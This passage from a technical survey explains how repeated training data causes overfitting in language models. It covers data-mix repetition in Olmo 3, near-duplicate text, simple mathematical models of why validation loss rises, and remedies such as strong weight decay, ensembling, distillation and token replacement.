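A finished model may tolerate less repetition. The group used a learning rate schedule designed for two trillion tokens but stopped after 200 billion, when the rate was still about 98% of its peak. In Li and colleagues' runs, overfitting began sooner when the learning rate decayed earlier, so 33 passes may not be safe for a model that is fully annealed.

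Smaller domains can be repeated too often even at tiny shares. With only 3 million tokens of music, a share of 0.1% means 67 passes in 200 billion tokens. For subsets of 3 and 30 million tokens, mixing in the music early helped less in long runs and sometimes did harm. Adding the 30-million-token subset only in the last 20 billion tokens, at a share of 1%, worked better and gives about seven passes. The same schedule gives 67 passes over the 3-million-token subset, and the model still overfitted.

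To predict when the loss will turn, Baek and colleagues fit training loss and the generalisation gap separately:

domain validation loss = (A·T^(−a) + C) + G·T^g,

where T is the number of pretraining tokens processed and the other constants depend on the domain's share, except A, which is fixed. The bracket is the training loss, which falls, and the last term is the gap, which grows. Using runs with shares of up to 5%, they correctly predicted that the run with a 10% share would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens. In their fits g is below 1, so the gap grows more and more slowly, whereas the four-parameter penalty of Lovelace and colleagues grows faster than the number of repetitions. The two results don't conflict, because not all of the gap is harm.

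Loss on general web text barely changed when the domain made up at most 5% of the training data, but was noticeably worse at 10%. Detecting both overfitting on a small domain and harm to other text may therefore require separate validation sets for the domain and for general text.

### Repetition in a large run

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes repetition in a large run in unusual detail. The developers first removed duplicates, cutting their web collection from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. They then repeated selected text, so that most of the remaining repetition would be deliberate and concentrated in good documents. They avoided repeating any domain more than about four to seven times. The last column of this table divides the tokens in the training mix by the tokens available.

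| Source | Available tokens | Tokens in the training mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14T | 4.51T | 0.6 |
| Academic PDFs | 972B | 805B | 0.8 |
| Code | 137B | 409B | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1B | 152B | 4.5 |
| Papers in LaTeX | 21.4B | 50.8B | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7B | 2.5B | 0.7 |

Individual pages vary around these averages, because the developers left out low-quality web pages and repeated some of the best ones. The developers call one pass through the whole mix an epoch, although the model reads the average mathematical page 4.5 times during that pass.

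Code, mathematics and LaTeX papers, the three sources with more than one pass on average, make up about 10% of the mix, the same share as in the controlled experiments. Extending the fit by Chudnovsky and colleagues to the larger, 32-billion-parameter Olmo model would put the most harmful repeat count at about two. That is no reason to think the Olmo mix was harmful, because the model is more than 90 times larger than any in the fit. Chudnovsky and colleagues warn that their formula must fail for very large models, where it eventually gives a repeat count below one. The formula also predicts only which repeat count does the most damage, not how much damage it does. In the experiments of Muennighoff and colleagues, four passes over an entire corpus did almost no harm to the largest model.

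The limit of four to seven passes is a cautious rule that draws on such earlier work. It is well below the 33 passes that a one-billion-parameter model tolerated on a small domain, but the Olmo models are much larger and trained for far longer.

### Near-duplicates

Removing duplicates by matching text catches copied pages and pages that differ only in a header, but not translations or thorough paraphrases. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that these semantic duplicates act more like exact repeats as models improve.

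The evidence comes from comparing the gradients of 1,000 web documents with those of altered or translated versions. A document's gradient is the direction in which training on it would move the model's parameters. In weaker models, the gradients of a document and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents. In stronger models, they were much more alike.

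To see what this could mean for a corpus, suppose n documents express K distinct meanings, all equally common, and let ρ be the similarity between the gradients of documents with the same meaning, from 0 to 1. Kazdan and colleagues derive an effective number of independent documents:

n_eff = n / [1 + ρ(n − 1)/K].

A corpus of ten million documents with one million distinct meanings has an effective size of ten million documents when ρ is 0, five million when ρ is 0.1, and fewer than one million when ρ is 1. Because ρ is higher for more capable models, the same corpus is effectively smaller for them.

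Larger corpora also contain more near-duplicates than small samples suggest. Researchers represented the meaning of 192 million documents as vectors and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour, in samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents. Similarity rose predictably with sample size up to about a million documents, then much faster beyond ten million. In a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents, the faster rise began in samples about a tenth as large. Replacing repeated text with machine-written text may therefore add less variety than the token count implies.

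The effect on loss is much less certain. Kazdan and colleagues did not have the resources to train models large enough to treat translations as duplicates, so they used exact repeats as a worst-case substitute. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random, with replacement, from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. With a small pool, the smaller models followed the normal scaling trend and the larger ones fell increasingly behind it. This confirms that pilot runs can fail to reveal the harm from exact repetition, but it does not show that paraphrases are equally harmful. Two documents with similar gradients may still differ in wording and detail, and a model could learn something useful from both.

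## Mathematical models of why repetition raises validation loss

Researchers have studied the effect of repeated text in models much simpler than a transformer, mostly forms of linear regression, because nobody can derive the effect for a full transformer from first principles. In these simpler models, they can calculate the loss on training examples and on new ones. A made-up example with two words shows the basic mechanism.

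### One context and two possible words

Suppose only two words can follow a certain context, A with a true probability of 0.6 and B with 0.4. The corpus contains this context once, followed by A. If the model gives A a probability of p, its training loss at that position is −ln p. Its expected loss on new text with the same context is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p).

| Model's probability for A (invented example) | Training loss | Expected validation loss |
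|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

Suppose a context is followed by A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, but the training data contains it only once, followed by A. Validation loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6, but training loss keeps falling as that probability approaches 1. Further passes therefore keep raising the probability of A, because the training data has no example of B in this context. If the model gives A a probability of 0.99 and B the remaining 0.01, its cross-entropy loss is 4.6 nats whenever B appears. Moving A's probability from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers training loss by 0.04 nats and raises validation loss by 0.62.

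The rise also has no upper limit. If gradient descent adjusts only the log-odds of A, ln(p/(1 − p)), the log-odds eventually grow as the logarithm of the number of steps. Validation loss then rises by about 0.28 nats each time the number of steps doubles.

The harm is smaller when the context occurs more often in the training data. If it occurs ten times and A follows seven times, training loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where the validation loss is only 0.02 nats above its minimum. This holds only if the model makes the same prediction at all ten occurrences. A model that can distinguish them by earlier text can memorise which word followed each one. That is a plausible reason why larger models overfit sooner, since long passages rarely recur and a large model can use more of their detail.

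### Unlimited loss in logistic regression

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. Logistic regression predicts one of two labels from a weighted sum of input features, and it uses the same cross-entropy loss. In their setting, the labels are partly random, as the next word is, and there are at least as many features as training examples. Every gradient step uses the whole training set, so each step is effectively one epoch.

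With that many features, some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, including those that got the less likely label by chance. Scaling up these weights makes every prediction more confident and lowers the training loss further, so gradient descent increases them without limit, and the expected loss on new examples goes to infinity. But if training stops at the right time, that loss approaches the best possible value as the number of examples grows, and the predicted probabilities approach the true ones.

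The error rate, or share of wrong predictions, doesn't always follow the loss. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the loss but not which label comes out ahead, so a model can have an enormous loss and still choose the right label fairly often. For a broad class of problems, the number of examples needed for a low error rate grows only polynomially if training stops early, but at least exponentially for any model that fits every training label. In a simulation by Wu and colleagues with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, both the loss and the error rate rose once the model had fitted all its training data.

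The theorem guarantees that a good stopping point exists, but the stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights. Nobody knows these weights in practice, so a developer still needs validation data to find a good stopping point.

### Errors that accumulate across epochs

Most theories of repeated training use squared error instead of cross-entropy because the equations are easier to solve. Their counterpart of validation loss is test error, the average squared error on new examples. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) uses such a model to show how the gap between training and test error gradually grows as training reuses the same data. Yang and colleagues extended the model to training in small batches over several epochs.

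In this model, each example has many hidden features, which are independent Gaussian random numbers. The variance of feature k falls as k^−b, so a few features vary a lot and most vary very little. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the features, with or without added noise. The predictor receives only N fixed random mixtures of the features. It learns one weight for each mixture from P training examples, so it has N trainable parameters.

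The predictor's mistakes can be described by a vector v, the difference between the correct weight on each feature and the weight the predictor has in effect learned. A gradient step on batch t changes v as follows:

new v = v − η·W·(1/B)·Ψᵀ(Ψv + noise),

where η is the learning rate, B is the number of examples in the batch, Ψ holds their features and W represents the random mixing. The expression in brackets is the error on each example. Multiplying by Ψᵀ turns those errors into a correction for each feature, and W blurs the correction because the predictor can adjust only mixtures.

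During the first epoch, v doesn't depend on batch t until the step that uses it. Part of the correction comes from chance patterns in that batch, such as a feature that happens to correlate with the noise, but these patterns are independent across batches and their effects partly cancel. In the second epoch, the same batch returns with the same noise, and v already contains the first correction. The chance parts of the two corrections are correlated and can add up. *Scaling Theory for SlowRunning*, an earlier version of this work, attributes systematic overfitting to these correlations across epochs. The randomness of individual batches adds variance within an epoch.

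Yang and colleagues follow the correlations through a whole run using dynamical mean-field theory, a method from statistical physics that replaces a large random system with equations for its averages. Some of these averages measure how similar the errors are at two points in training. Others, called responses, measure how a small disturbance at one point changes the errors later. In the equations, training error differs from test error only through responses to earlier uses of the same batch. No batch has been used before in the first epoch, so the two errors are equal, just as training and validation loss match during the first pass in a real run. Each additional epoch adds another earlier use of each batch, and the errors separate.

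The equations closely match direct simulations of the random-feature model. A theorem also bounds their error, which shrinks as N and B grow. The theorem applies to a fixed number of features and a fixed number of updates, so it doesn't cover the long-run behaviour described below.

### Growth as the square root of training time

To model late training, Yang and colleagues take the limit of very small updates, remove the noise, and set the number of parameters equal to the number of examples (N = P). Training time τ is the learning rate times the number of updates. The contribution of feature k to the correct answer falls as k^−a, with a between 1 and b + 1.

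Early in training the predictor learns the features in order of variance, reaching feature k after a time of about k^b, and test error falls. By a time of about P^b it has learned roughly as many features as there are examples. From then on, test error contains a growing part:

growing part ∝ P^−(a − 1 + b/2)·√τ.

Training four times as long doubles it. With a = b = 2, the values used in some of the simulations, a tenfold increase in both examples and parameters delays the growth by a factor of 100 in training time and makes the growing part 100 times smaller at any given late time.

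A rough argument, simpler than the one in the paper, shows where the square root comes from. Some combinations of weights barely affect the predictions on the training examples. Removing a small training error through such a combination takes a large change in the weights, which can badly distort predictions on new examples. If s measures how strongly a combination affects the training predictions, gradient descent takes a time of about 1/s to fit it, and fitting it adds test error proportional to 1/s. When N = P, the number of combinations near strength s is proportional to 1/√s for small s. By time τ the predictor has fitted those with s above 1/τ, and adding up their contributions gives

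∫ s^(−1/2)·s^(−1) ds from 1/τ upward ∝ √τ.

If N is clearly larger or smaller than P, the only combinations with strengths arbitrarily close to zero are those that never change, so the growth stops. The paper reaches the same conclusion from its own equations, in which a term that vanishes at N = P stays positive otherwise. Its general theorem on the square root assumes an approximation for late training that the group has not proved for the full equations.

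Noise in the answers adds another growing part, proportional to σ²·P^(−b/2)·√τ, where σ² is the variance of the noise. It becomes larger relative to the noiseless part as the number of examples increases. The noisy case is probably closer to language, in which the next word is rarely certain.

### Which part of the error grows

Suppose K predictors train on the same examples in the same order, each with its own random mixtures. Let S be the expected squared error of one predictor and C the expected product of the errors of two different predictors on the same input. Squaring the average of K errors produces K terms of the first kind and K(K − 1) of the second, so the test error of the averaged prediction is

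[K·S + K(K − 1)·C]/K² = C + (S − C)/K.

C is the part of the test error that all the predictors share, including any error caused by the shared training data, and S − C is the part that varies between predictors. At N = P and without noise, C stays bounded while S grows as √τ, so late in training all the growth is in S − C. For example, if C = 0.2 and S = 1.0, averaging four predictors lowers the test error from 1.0 to 0.4.

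In the two-word case, by contrast, every model that sees A once becomes too confident about A, so averaging several of them wouldn't correct the mistake. Both mechanisms could operate in a language model. In the language models that Yang and colleagues trained, the part of the loss that averaging can remove grew about tenfold by epoch 40, which is evidence that variation between models accounts for some of the rise.

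The theory assumes squared error and fixed Gaussian features, whereas a transformer learns its own features. It also assumes plain gradient descent and the same batch order in every epoch, although many developers reshuffle the text between epochs. Nobody knows how the numbers of features and examples in the theory correspond to parameters and tokens, so it can't predict the best epoch of a real run.

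### Why copies weigh more than independent examples

The random-feature theory assumes that every example is repeated equally often. Chudnovsky and colleagues built a regression model in which only part of the data repeats, to explain why a moderate number of repeats harmed their language models most.

Each example has many independent inputs, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of all of them, without noise. The learner receives only the first m inputs. The contribution of the hidden inputs therefore acts like noise, and in a finite sample some of it correlates by chance with the visible inputs. The learner fits this chance correlation as if it were a real pattern. Its training set contains n examples that appear once and d examples that appear r times each, and it finds the weights with the lowest squared error over all n + rd rows.

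Let C_u and C_d be matrices that summarise the visible inputs of the unique and the repeated examples. The expected test error, in units of the variance of the hidden contribution, is

1 + tr[(C_u + rC_d)^(−1)·(C_u + r²C_d)·(C_u + rC_d)^(−1)],

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The 1 is the error from the hidden inputs themselves, which the learner can't avoid. The rest comes from false patterns.

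The model depends on the difference between r and r². Adding r independent examples gives the learner r times as much information about the visible inputs as adding one, and the variance of the summed noise is also r times as large, because independent errors partly cancel. Adding r copies of one example repeats the same noise, so the sum is r times the original noise and its variance is r² times as large. The learner treats the copies as r separate confirmations of a pattern it has seen only once.

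A simplified case, which is not in the paper, shows why the damage peaks. Take m = 100 visible inputs and 10,000 rows, of which 1,000 are copies. Assume that the unique examples cover all 100 directions in the space of visible inputs evenly and that each repeated example lies along its own direction. The formulas for training and test error then give:

| 1,000 of the 10,000 rows | Training error | Test error |
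|---|---|---|
| 1,000 further unique examples | 0.990 | 1.010 |
| 100 examples, 10 copies each | 0.981 | 1.019 |
| 10 examples, 100 copies each | 0.938 | 1.038 |
| 1 example, 1,000 copies | 0.898 | 1.019 |

Training error falls with each row of the table, but test error is highest in the third. When each repeated example has ten copies, the unique examples still have most of the influence in every direction. With 100 copies, the repeated examples have slightly more influence than the unique ones in ten directions and distort the fit there. With 1,000 copies, one example almost completely determines the fit in its own direction, but the other 99 directions are unaffected. The harm per repeated example levels off as r grows, while the number of repeated examples keeps falling.

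Chudnovsky and colleagues' own simulations also showed the most harm at an intermediate number of copies. As m increased, the peak shifted towards a larger set of repeated examples. In language models, the most harmful set also grows with model size.

The theory matches the language models less well on the effect of training length. In the simplified case, the peak lies near r = n/m, so a longer run would move it to a higher repeat count, and increasing n and m together would not move it. Neither happened in the language models, where the peak depended mainly on model size. The paper reports that its formulas suggest only a weak dependence on n, but this can't be true in general if the simplified case is representative.

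The model also does not describe ordinary multi-epoch training. If every example appears r times, C_u is zero and r cancels out of the formula, so repeating the whole corpus has no effect. In the model, the learner has already found the best fit to its data, and there is no training time during which it could get worse.

### When another epoch is worth as much as new data

Yan and colleagues also built a theory of how much new data, used for one epoch, would match the effect of training on a repeated dataset. They divide that amount by the size of the dataset and call the result the effective reuse rate. If ten epochs on a million examples work as well as one epoch on six million, the rate is 6.

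Their main theorem concerns linear regression with noisy answers and d inputs, trained by gradient descent on one example at a time. Write M for the number of epochs and P for the number of examples. As P grows,

effective reuse rate ≈ M, when M is much smaller than log P,

effective reuse rate ≈ [tr(H)/(4·λ_min·d)]·log P, when M is much larger than log P.

H is the covariance matrix of the inputs, tr(H) is the sum of their variances, and λ_min is the variance in the direction where the inputs vary least. At first, an extra epoch helps about as much as the same amount of new data. Later, the benefit of repetition reaches a ceiling, which is higher for larger datasets. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the fraction is 1/4, and repeating a billion examples is worth at most about as much as seeing five billion examples once.

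An approximation from the proof explains both results. After M epochs with a constant learning rate η, the test error above the unavoidable noise is roughly

c·e^(−2·λ_min·η·M·P) + η·σ²·tr(H)/4 + σ²·d/(2P).

The first term is the error from what the model hasn't learned yet, the second is from the jitter of individual updates, and the third is from having only P noisy examples. More epochs allow a smaller learning rate, which reduces the jitter and still leaves enough time to learn, so the first two terms can both shrink. The third term doesn't depend on M, so more epochs can't reduce it, and further passes stop helping once it dominates.

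In this model, extra epochs never do harm. The theorem uses the best learning rate for each number of epochs, and there are far more examples than parameters, so even a perfect fit to the training data has only a modest test error. A language model with more parameters than unique tokens is in a very different situation.

The theorem also requires that inputs vary in every direction, that every true weight be nonzero, and that M grow no faster than P^0.1. Taken literally, it establishes the ceiling only for extremely large datasets, because P^0.1 exceeds log P only beyond about 3 × 10^15 examples. But Yan and colleagues chose the exponent for convenience, and their simulations with 100 inputs show the same levelling off at ordinary dataset sizes.

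The logarithm also depends on the constant learning rate. With a suitable decaying rate, a single pass already comes within a constant factor of the best possible error, which leaves less for later epochs to improve. The reuse rate then has an upper limit that doesn't grow with P. Most finished language models were trained with a decaying learning rate, so for them the theorem is weak evidence that a larger corpus can be repeated more times.

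In a second version of the model, the data is more like text. Each example contains a single feature, and a few features are common while most are rare. The ceiling then grows as a power of P instead of its logarithm. In a simulation where the theory predicts an exponent of 0.286, the fitted value was 0.279. More data brings in more rare features that the model has seen but not fully learned, and repetition helps it learn them. The answers in this version contain no noise for the model to memorise.

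*Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) had earlier shown that training for a moderate number of epochs gives an error of the same order as an equally long run on new data. Yan and colleagues showed, more precisely, that the two errors become almost equal.

### Comparing the models with real runs

Each model accounts for some of what happens in language models. In this table, "not covered" means that the analysis doesn't address the pattern.

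| Pattern in language models | Logistic regression | Random features | Duplicated samples | Reuse theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on new data falls, then rises | Yes | Yes, at N = P | No | No |
| Training and validation loss agree on the first pass | Not covered | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |
| The first few epochs are nearly as good as new text | Not covered | Yes, while reuse effects are small | Not covered | Yes |
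| A middling number of repeats does the most harm | Not covered | Not covered | Yes | Not covered |

Of these mathematical models, only logistic regression uses the same loss as a language model. It also best explains how the model that Shin and Kim trained on artificial text could end up worse than a uniform guess.

None of the mathematical models fully explains the effect of language model size. In the random-feature theory, loss grows without limit only at N = P, so this shouldn't happen to a predictor with far more parameters than examples. Language models show no sign of such an improvement at larger sizes. In Chai and Xiong's runs, repetition did more harm to larger models from four epochs upward. At 32 epochs, the loss of a 31-million-parameter model was 1.4 times its value after equally long training on new text. For a 472-million-parameter model, the ratio was 3.8. All of these language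 models might still lie below the point that corresponds to N = P, but this can't be tested until someone works out where that point is.

The rate of growth doesn't match either. The penalties that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to language models grow in proportion to the number of repetitions or faster, whereas the growing part of the error in the random-feature theory increases only as the square root of time. The language models were trained for at most 16 epochs, which may be too few to reach the late stage that the theory describes. Another possible explanation is that cross-entropy behaves differently from squared error.

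The random-feature theory also has an implication for the best number of epochs that the paper does not state. One epoch takes a training time of ηP/B, so overfitting that begins at a time of about P^b begins after a number of epochs proportional to P^(b−1), if the learning rate and batch size stay the same. With b = 2, making the model and the dataset ten times larger would delay overfitting from, say, epoch 10 to epoch 100. Neither the runs of Kim and colleagues nor the trends Yang and colleagues fitted to their own language models show such a delay.

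## What regularisation, ensembling and other objectives change

If overfitting causes validation loss to rise, regularisers should lower that loss, because they make it harder for a model to fit the peculiarities of its training text. Experiments with regularisers therefore test the cause of the rise as well as offering a remedy. The test is most convincing when the same regulariser makes a model worse if its training text never repeats, because the benefit on repeated text then can't come from better training in general.

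A method may improve the best checkpoint by lowering the minimum validation loss, or it may only delay or flatten the rise that follows, which helps little if the developer stops early anyway. The loss at the end of a long run doesn't show which of these happened.

### Weight decay

AdamW, a common optimiser for language models, applies weight decay through the first term of its update:

w ← (1 − ηλ)·w − η·u,

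where η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay and u is the step that the optimiser computes from the gradient. Whatever one update adds to the weights fades by a fraction ηλ at every later update, unless new updates renew it. After n updates, about e^(−ηλn) of it remains.

With the usual weight decay (λ) of 0.1, Kim and colleagues got their best 300-million-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.001. When they tuned weight decay too, the best settings were a λ of 1.6 and a learning rate of 0.003, which shrank the weights 48 times as fast. At the peak learning rate, 92% of an update's contribution to the weights would remain after one pass over the data (roughly 800 updates) with the usual settings, but only 2% with the tuned ones. With the tuned settings, a detail found in a single passage therefore mostly fades before that passage is repeated, while training keeps reinforcing patterns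 found throughout the corpus.

This picture is rough, because the fading slows as the learning rate falls towards zero. But it fits the group's observation that losses under strong decay fall slowly for most of the run and then quickly near the end. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run can look worse than one from a run with ordinary decay, even if the finished model is better.

The best settings depend on model size. These are the tuned values for 200 million tokens:

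| Parameters | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay, λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300M | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600M | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4B | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, larger models were better again. The loss fell with every increase in size and closely followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, with N in billions.

The 300-million-parameter model reached a loss of 3.57 nats, well below 3.75, the best result at any size with ordinary weight decay. The estimated limit of 3.43 as model size grows is less certain, because it comes from fitting three constants to four models. Repeating the fit with other seeds changed the estimate by up to 0.02 nats.

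Each model size needed its own weight decay (λ) and number of epochs. When Kim and colleagues used the smallest model's λ of 0.8 for every size, the loss no longer fell steadily as the models grew. Using 16 epochs for every size made the gains level off sooner. The best λ stayed near 0.8 across their corpora when parameters and text grew in proportion, so very strong weight decay helps models that are large relative to their corpus.

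### The price of strong decay

The improvement could come from the higher learning rate that strong decay allowed, rather than from less overfitting. In a cleaner test, Lovelace and colleagues changed only λ, keeping the learning rate fixed, and fitted their penalty law separately at each value of λ. In this law, P sets the size of the penalty for repetition, and E is the floor on the loss.

| Weight decay, λ | P | E |
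|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising the weight decay λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts the penalty for repetition by about 70%, but it also makes single-epoch training worse. For a model of 250 million parameters trained once on 5 billion tokens, the fitted constants give a loss of 2.85 nats at λ = 0.1 and 2.99 at λ = 1.0. The stronger decay helps only when text repeats, which is good evidence that overfitting caused the harm it removes.

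On a small corpus, strong weight decay delays the rise in validation loss and lowers its minimum. Under the one-parameter law, for a model with 250 million parameters and a corpus of 200 million tokens, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 increases the best epoch count from 8.4 to 15.6 and lowers the predicted loss at that count from 3.27 to 3.18 nats. Kim and colleagues saw a similar doubling of the best epoch count when they tuned weight decay.

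Which setting wins depends on compute. With little compute, the model makes few passes and the higher floor matters more. With more compute, the saving on repetition eventually outweighs it. For 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues predicted that a λ of 1.0 would overtake 0.1 at about 3 × 10^18 operations, and for 500 million tokens at about 10^19. They then trained the model size and epoch count that their law recommended for each setting (losses converted here from perplexity to nats):

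| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250M | 3 × 10^18 | 350M, 6 epochs: 3.15 | 350M, 6 epochs: 3.13 |
| 250M | 5 × 10^18 | 700M, 5 epochs: 3.13 | 550M, 6 epochs: 3.08 |
| 250M | 1 × 10^19 | 3B, 2 epochs: 3.14 | 1B, 6 epochs: 3.01 |
| 500M | 1 × 10^19 | 700M, 5 epochs: 2.92 | 830M, 4 epochs: 2.93 |
| 500M | 3 × 10^19 | 5B, 2 epochs: 2.90 | 2.5B, 4 epochs: 2.81 |

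Ordinary and strong decay perform nearly equally close to the predicted crossovers, and strong decay does better beyond them. On 250 million tokens, more than tripling the compute barely reduced the loss with ordinary decay, but reduced it by 0.12 nats with strong decay. Even stronger decay helps only when text is very scarce. The law predicts that a λ of 3.0 does better on 100 million tokens above 3 × 10^18 operations, but not on 400 million tokens at any point in the range studied.

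The effect of a given λ depends on the learning rate and the number of updates per epoch. Lovelace and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0002 and about 3,050 updates for each pass over 200 million tokens. At a λ of 1.0, just over half of an update's contribution would remain after one such pass, compared with 2% in the tuned 300-million-parameter model above. Their "strong" setting is therefore much milder than the tuned one, and copying a λ from either study into a different training setup could give far too much decay or too little.

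### Averaging several models

An ensemble attacks overfitting without limiting how closely each model fits the text. Several models train separately on the same corpus, and their predictions are averaged when the ensemble is used. Kim and colleagues average the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities, which amounts to

p(token) ∝ [p₁(token)·p₂(token)···p_K(token)]^(1/K).

Suppose two overfitted models each give the correct token, A, a probability of only 0.10. One gives B 0.85 and C 0.05, and the other does the reverse. Averaging their logits raises the probability of A to 0.195, so the loss falls from 2.30 to 1.63 nats. If both models had given B 0.85 and C 0.05, averaging would have changed nothing.

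Adding more 300-million-parameter models to the ensemble, each with the settings that were best for a single model, lowered the loss towards an estimated limit of 3.34 nats. The gap to this limit shrank roughly as 1/K for K models, as in the random-feature theory. An ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43 nats, the estimated limit for a single model as its size increases.

The best settings for a member of a large ensemble differ from those for a single model. Doubling the epochs and halving the weight decay lowered the limit that the ensemble's loss approaches as members are added to 3.27 nats. A single model trained this way had a loss of 3.71, 0.14 nats worse than the best single model, but eight of them together reached 3.32. If the excess over the limit falls exactly as 1/K for K members, the two recipes are equal at three members, and the overfitted members have the lower loss in larger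 ensembles. Some of what a model learns after its own best epoch must therefore be useful on new text, but errors specific to that model hide the benefit.

Ensemble members have to learn separately. Changing only the starting parameters or only the order of the text gave most of the gain, but training ten models jointly, as parts of one large model, beat a single model by only 0.02 nats. Small members aren't always a good choice, since even the estimated limit for 150-million-parameter members was worse than a loss of 3.43.

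Yang and colleagues found larger gains from ensembling without weight decay. They compared ensembles of four models with wider or deeper single models that had the same total number of parameters and the same training budget. The ensembles' lowest losses were 0.12 to 0.20 nats below those of the single models. The best number of epochs also grew as K^0.27, where K is the number of ensemble members, so four members could usefully train for about 1.45 times as many epochs as one.

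This comparison probably favours ensembles, because the lack of weight decay harms larger single models most. But ensembles still have an advantage when decay is tuned. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, an ensemble of four 300-million-parameter models reached a loss of about 3.37 nats, compared with about 3.47 predicted by the fitted law for a single model with 1.4 billion parameters.

They estimate that increasing both the number of models in the ensemble and their size without limit would bring the loss to 3.17 nats, and that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The figure depends on an extrapolation from another extrapolation, and they advise treating such limits as rough estimates. To match the best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, the usual recipe would need 3.75 times as much text. Fits to corpora of up to 1.6 billion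 tokens suggest that the multiplier stays about constant as the corpus grows, but four corpus sizes are weak evidence for that.

### Distilling an ensemble into one model

Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one member. Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an existing one, can avoid most of that compute. Kim and colleagues generated text from the members of an eight-model ensemble and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original corpus.

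The new model reached a loss of 3.36 nats and kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model. It made 16 passes over the real text and processed nine generated tokens for every real one, about 33 billion tokens in all. Its best weight decay returned to 0.1, which suggests that the generated text provided much of the regularisation.

More surprisingly, distilling a model into a new one of the same size can lower the loss. A teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of 3.43 when the student trained on both real and generated text. The real text was essential, because a student trained only on generated text ended at 4.07. One theory treats self-distillation as an implicit ensemble of the teacher and the newly initialised student, which would explain how a student can outperform its teacher without new information about the world.

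Another way to distil is to train on the teacher's probabilities instead of on sampled text. This could limit overfitting in the earlier two-word example, where training on the text alone pushes the probability of A far above its true value of 0.6. If the teacher gives A a probability of 0.7, and the teacher's probabilities and the text have equal weight in the loss, training loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.85. The expected validation loss is then 0.86 nats, compared with 1.85 nats at a probability of 0.99.

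*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with a form of ensembling that takes little compute. It raises the learning rate and lowers it again every two epochs, and saves a snapshot of the model at the end of each cycle. Weight decay moves the opposite way, so it is strongest just before each save. After some initial cycles, the model also trains on the previous snapshot's predicted probabilities. The final prediction is a weighted average of the snapshots' predictions, with the weights chosen using a separate held-out set.

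The snapshot method was tested with a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. Two runs of 128 epochs each gave 128 snapshots, which together reached a loss of 3.003 nats. Eight independent models trained for 32 epochs each, also 256 epochs in total, reached 3.048. The snapshot method matched the eight models' loss after about 56 epochs in total, or 67 if limited to eight snapshots.

These gains also level off. Going from 256 to 960 total epochs lowered the loss by only another 0.016 nats. Still, each run passed over the corpus 128 times, whereas the largest unregularised model of Yang and colleagues performed best after 6 passes over the same amount of FineWeb text. The number of useful epochs therefore depends heavily on how a developer uses the extra passes.

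### Dropout and random tokens

Dropout, which is applied only during training, makes a passage harder to memorise because recall can't depend on any fixed set of units. Xue and colleagues found it very effective against multi-epoch degradation in T5 models, but larger models needed careful tuning of the dropout rate. To save compute, they suggested tuning the rate on a mixture-of-experts model with a similar number of parameters, which overfits in much the same way. Kim and colleagues expect dropout would improve their results further but did not test it, so their experiments don't show how much it adds to strong weight decay.

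Random-token replacement adds noise to the text by swapping a share of the input tokens for random ones, but still trains the model to predict the original next token. At a replacement rate of 15%, a 20-token stretch of context stays intact only about 4% of the time, so the model rarely trains on exactly the same passage twice.

In an experiment by Shin and Kim, replacement reduced the damage that memorisation did to predictions on new text, but it did not reduce the memorisation itself. On two of three artificial texts from their Markov chains, replacement cut the rise in validation loss after the minimum by about 60%. Yet the training loss was the same or lower, and the models reproduced more of the training passages word for word.

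Their explanation is that a model trained on unreliable context learns to hedge. In the Markov chain, the best prediction after a possibly corrupted context is

Q = a·P + (1 − a)·π,

where P is the true distribution after that context, π is the overall frequency of each token and a is the probability that the context is genuine. If a is 0.85, a token with an overall frequency of 1% can't get a probability much below 0.0015. An overconfident model that would have given it 0.0001, at a loss of 9.2 nats, then has a loss of about 6.5. Where the text really is predictable, the same hedging does harm: a correct prediction of 0.95 for that token drops to 0.81, which adds 0.16 nats.

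Replacement does harm immediately but helps only once the model overfits. When there was so much artificial text that it hardly repeated, replacement raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.05 nats. On the scarce text, it did not lower the minimum loss at any tested level of predictability under the standard recipe.

Results on real text are a little better. For the 336-million-parameter model on Korean web pages, replacement lowered the loss after 22 epochs by 0.93 nats but lowered the minimum loss by only 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.08. Early stopping would have helped far more by avoiding the baseline's entire rise of about 2.5 nats. On code, replacement improved the final loss by 0.24 nats but made the minimum about 0.06 nats worse.

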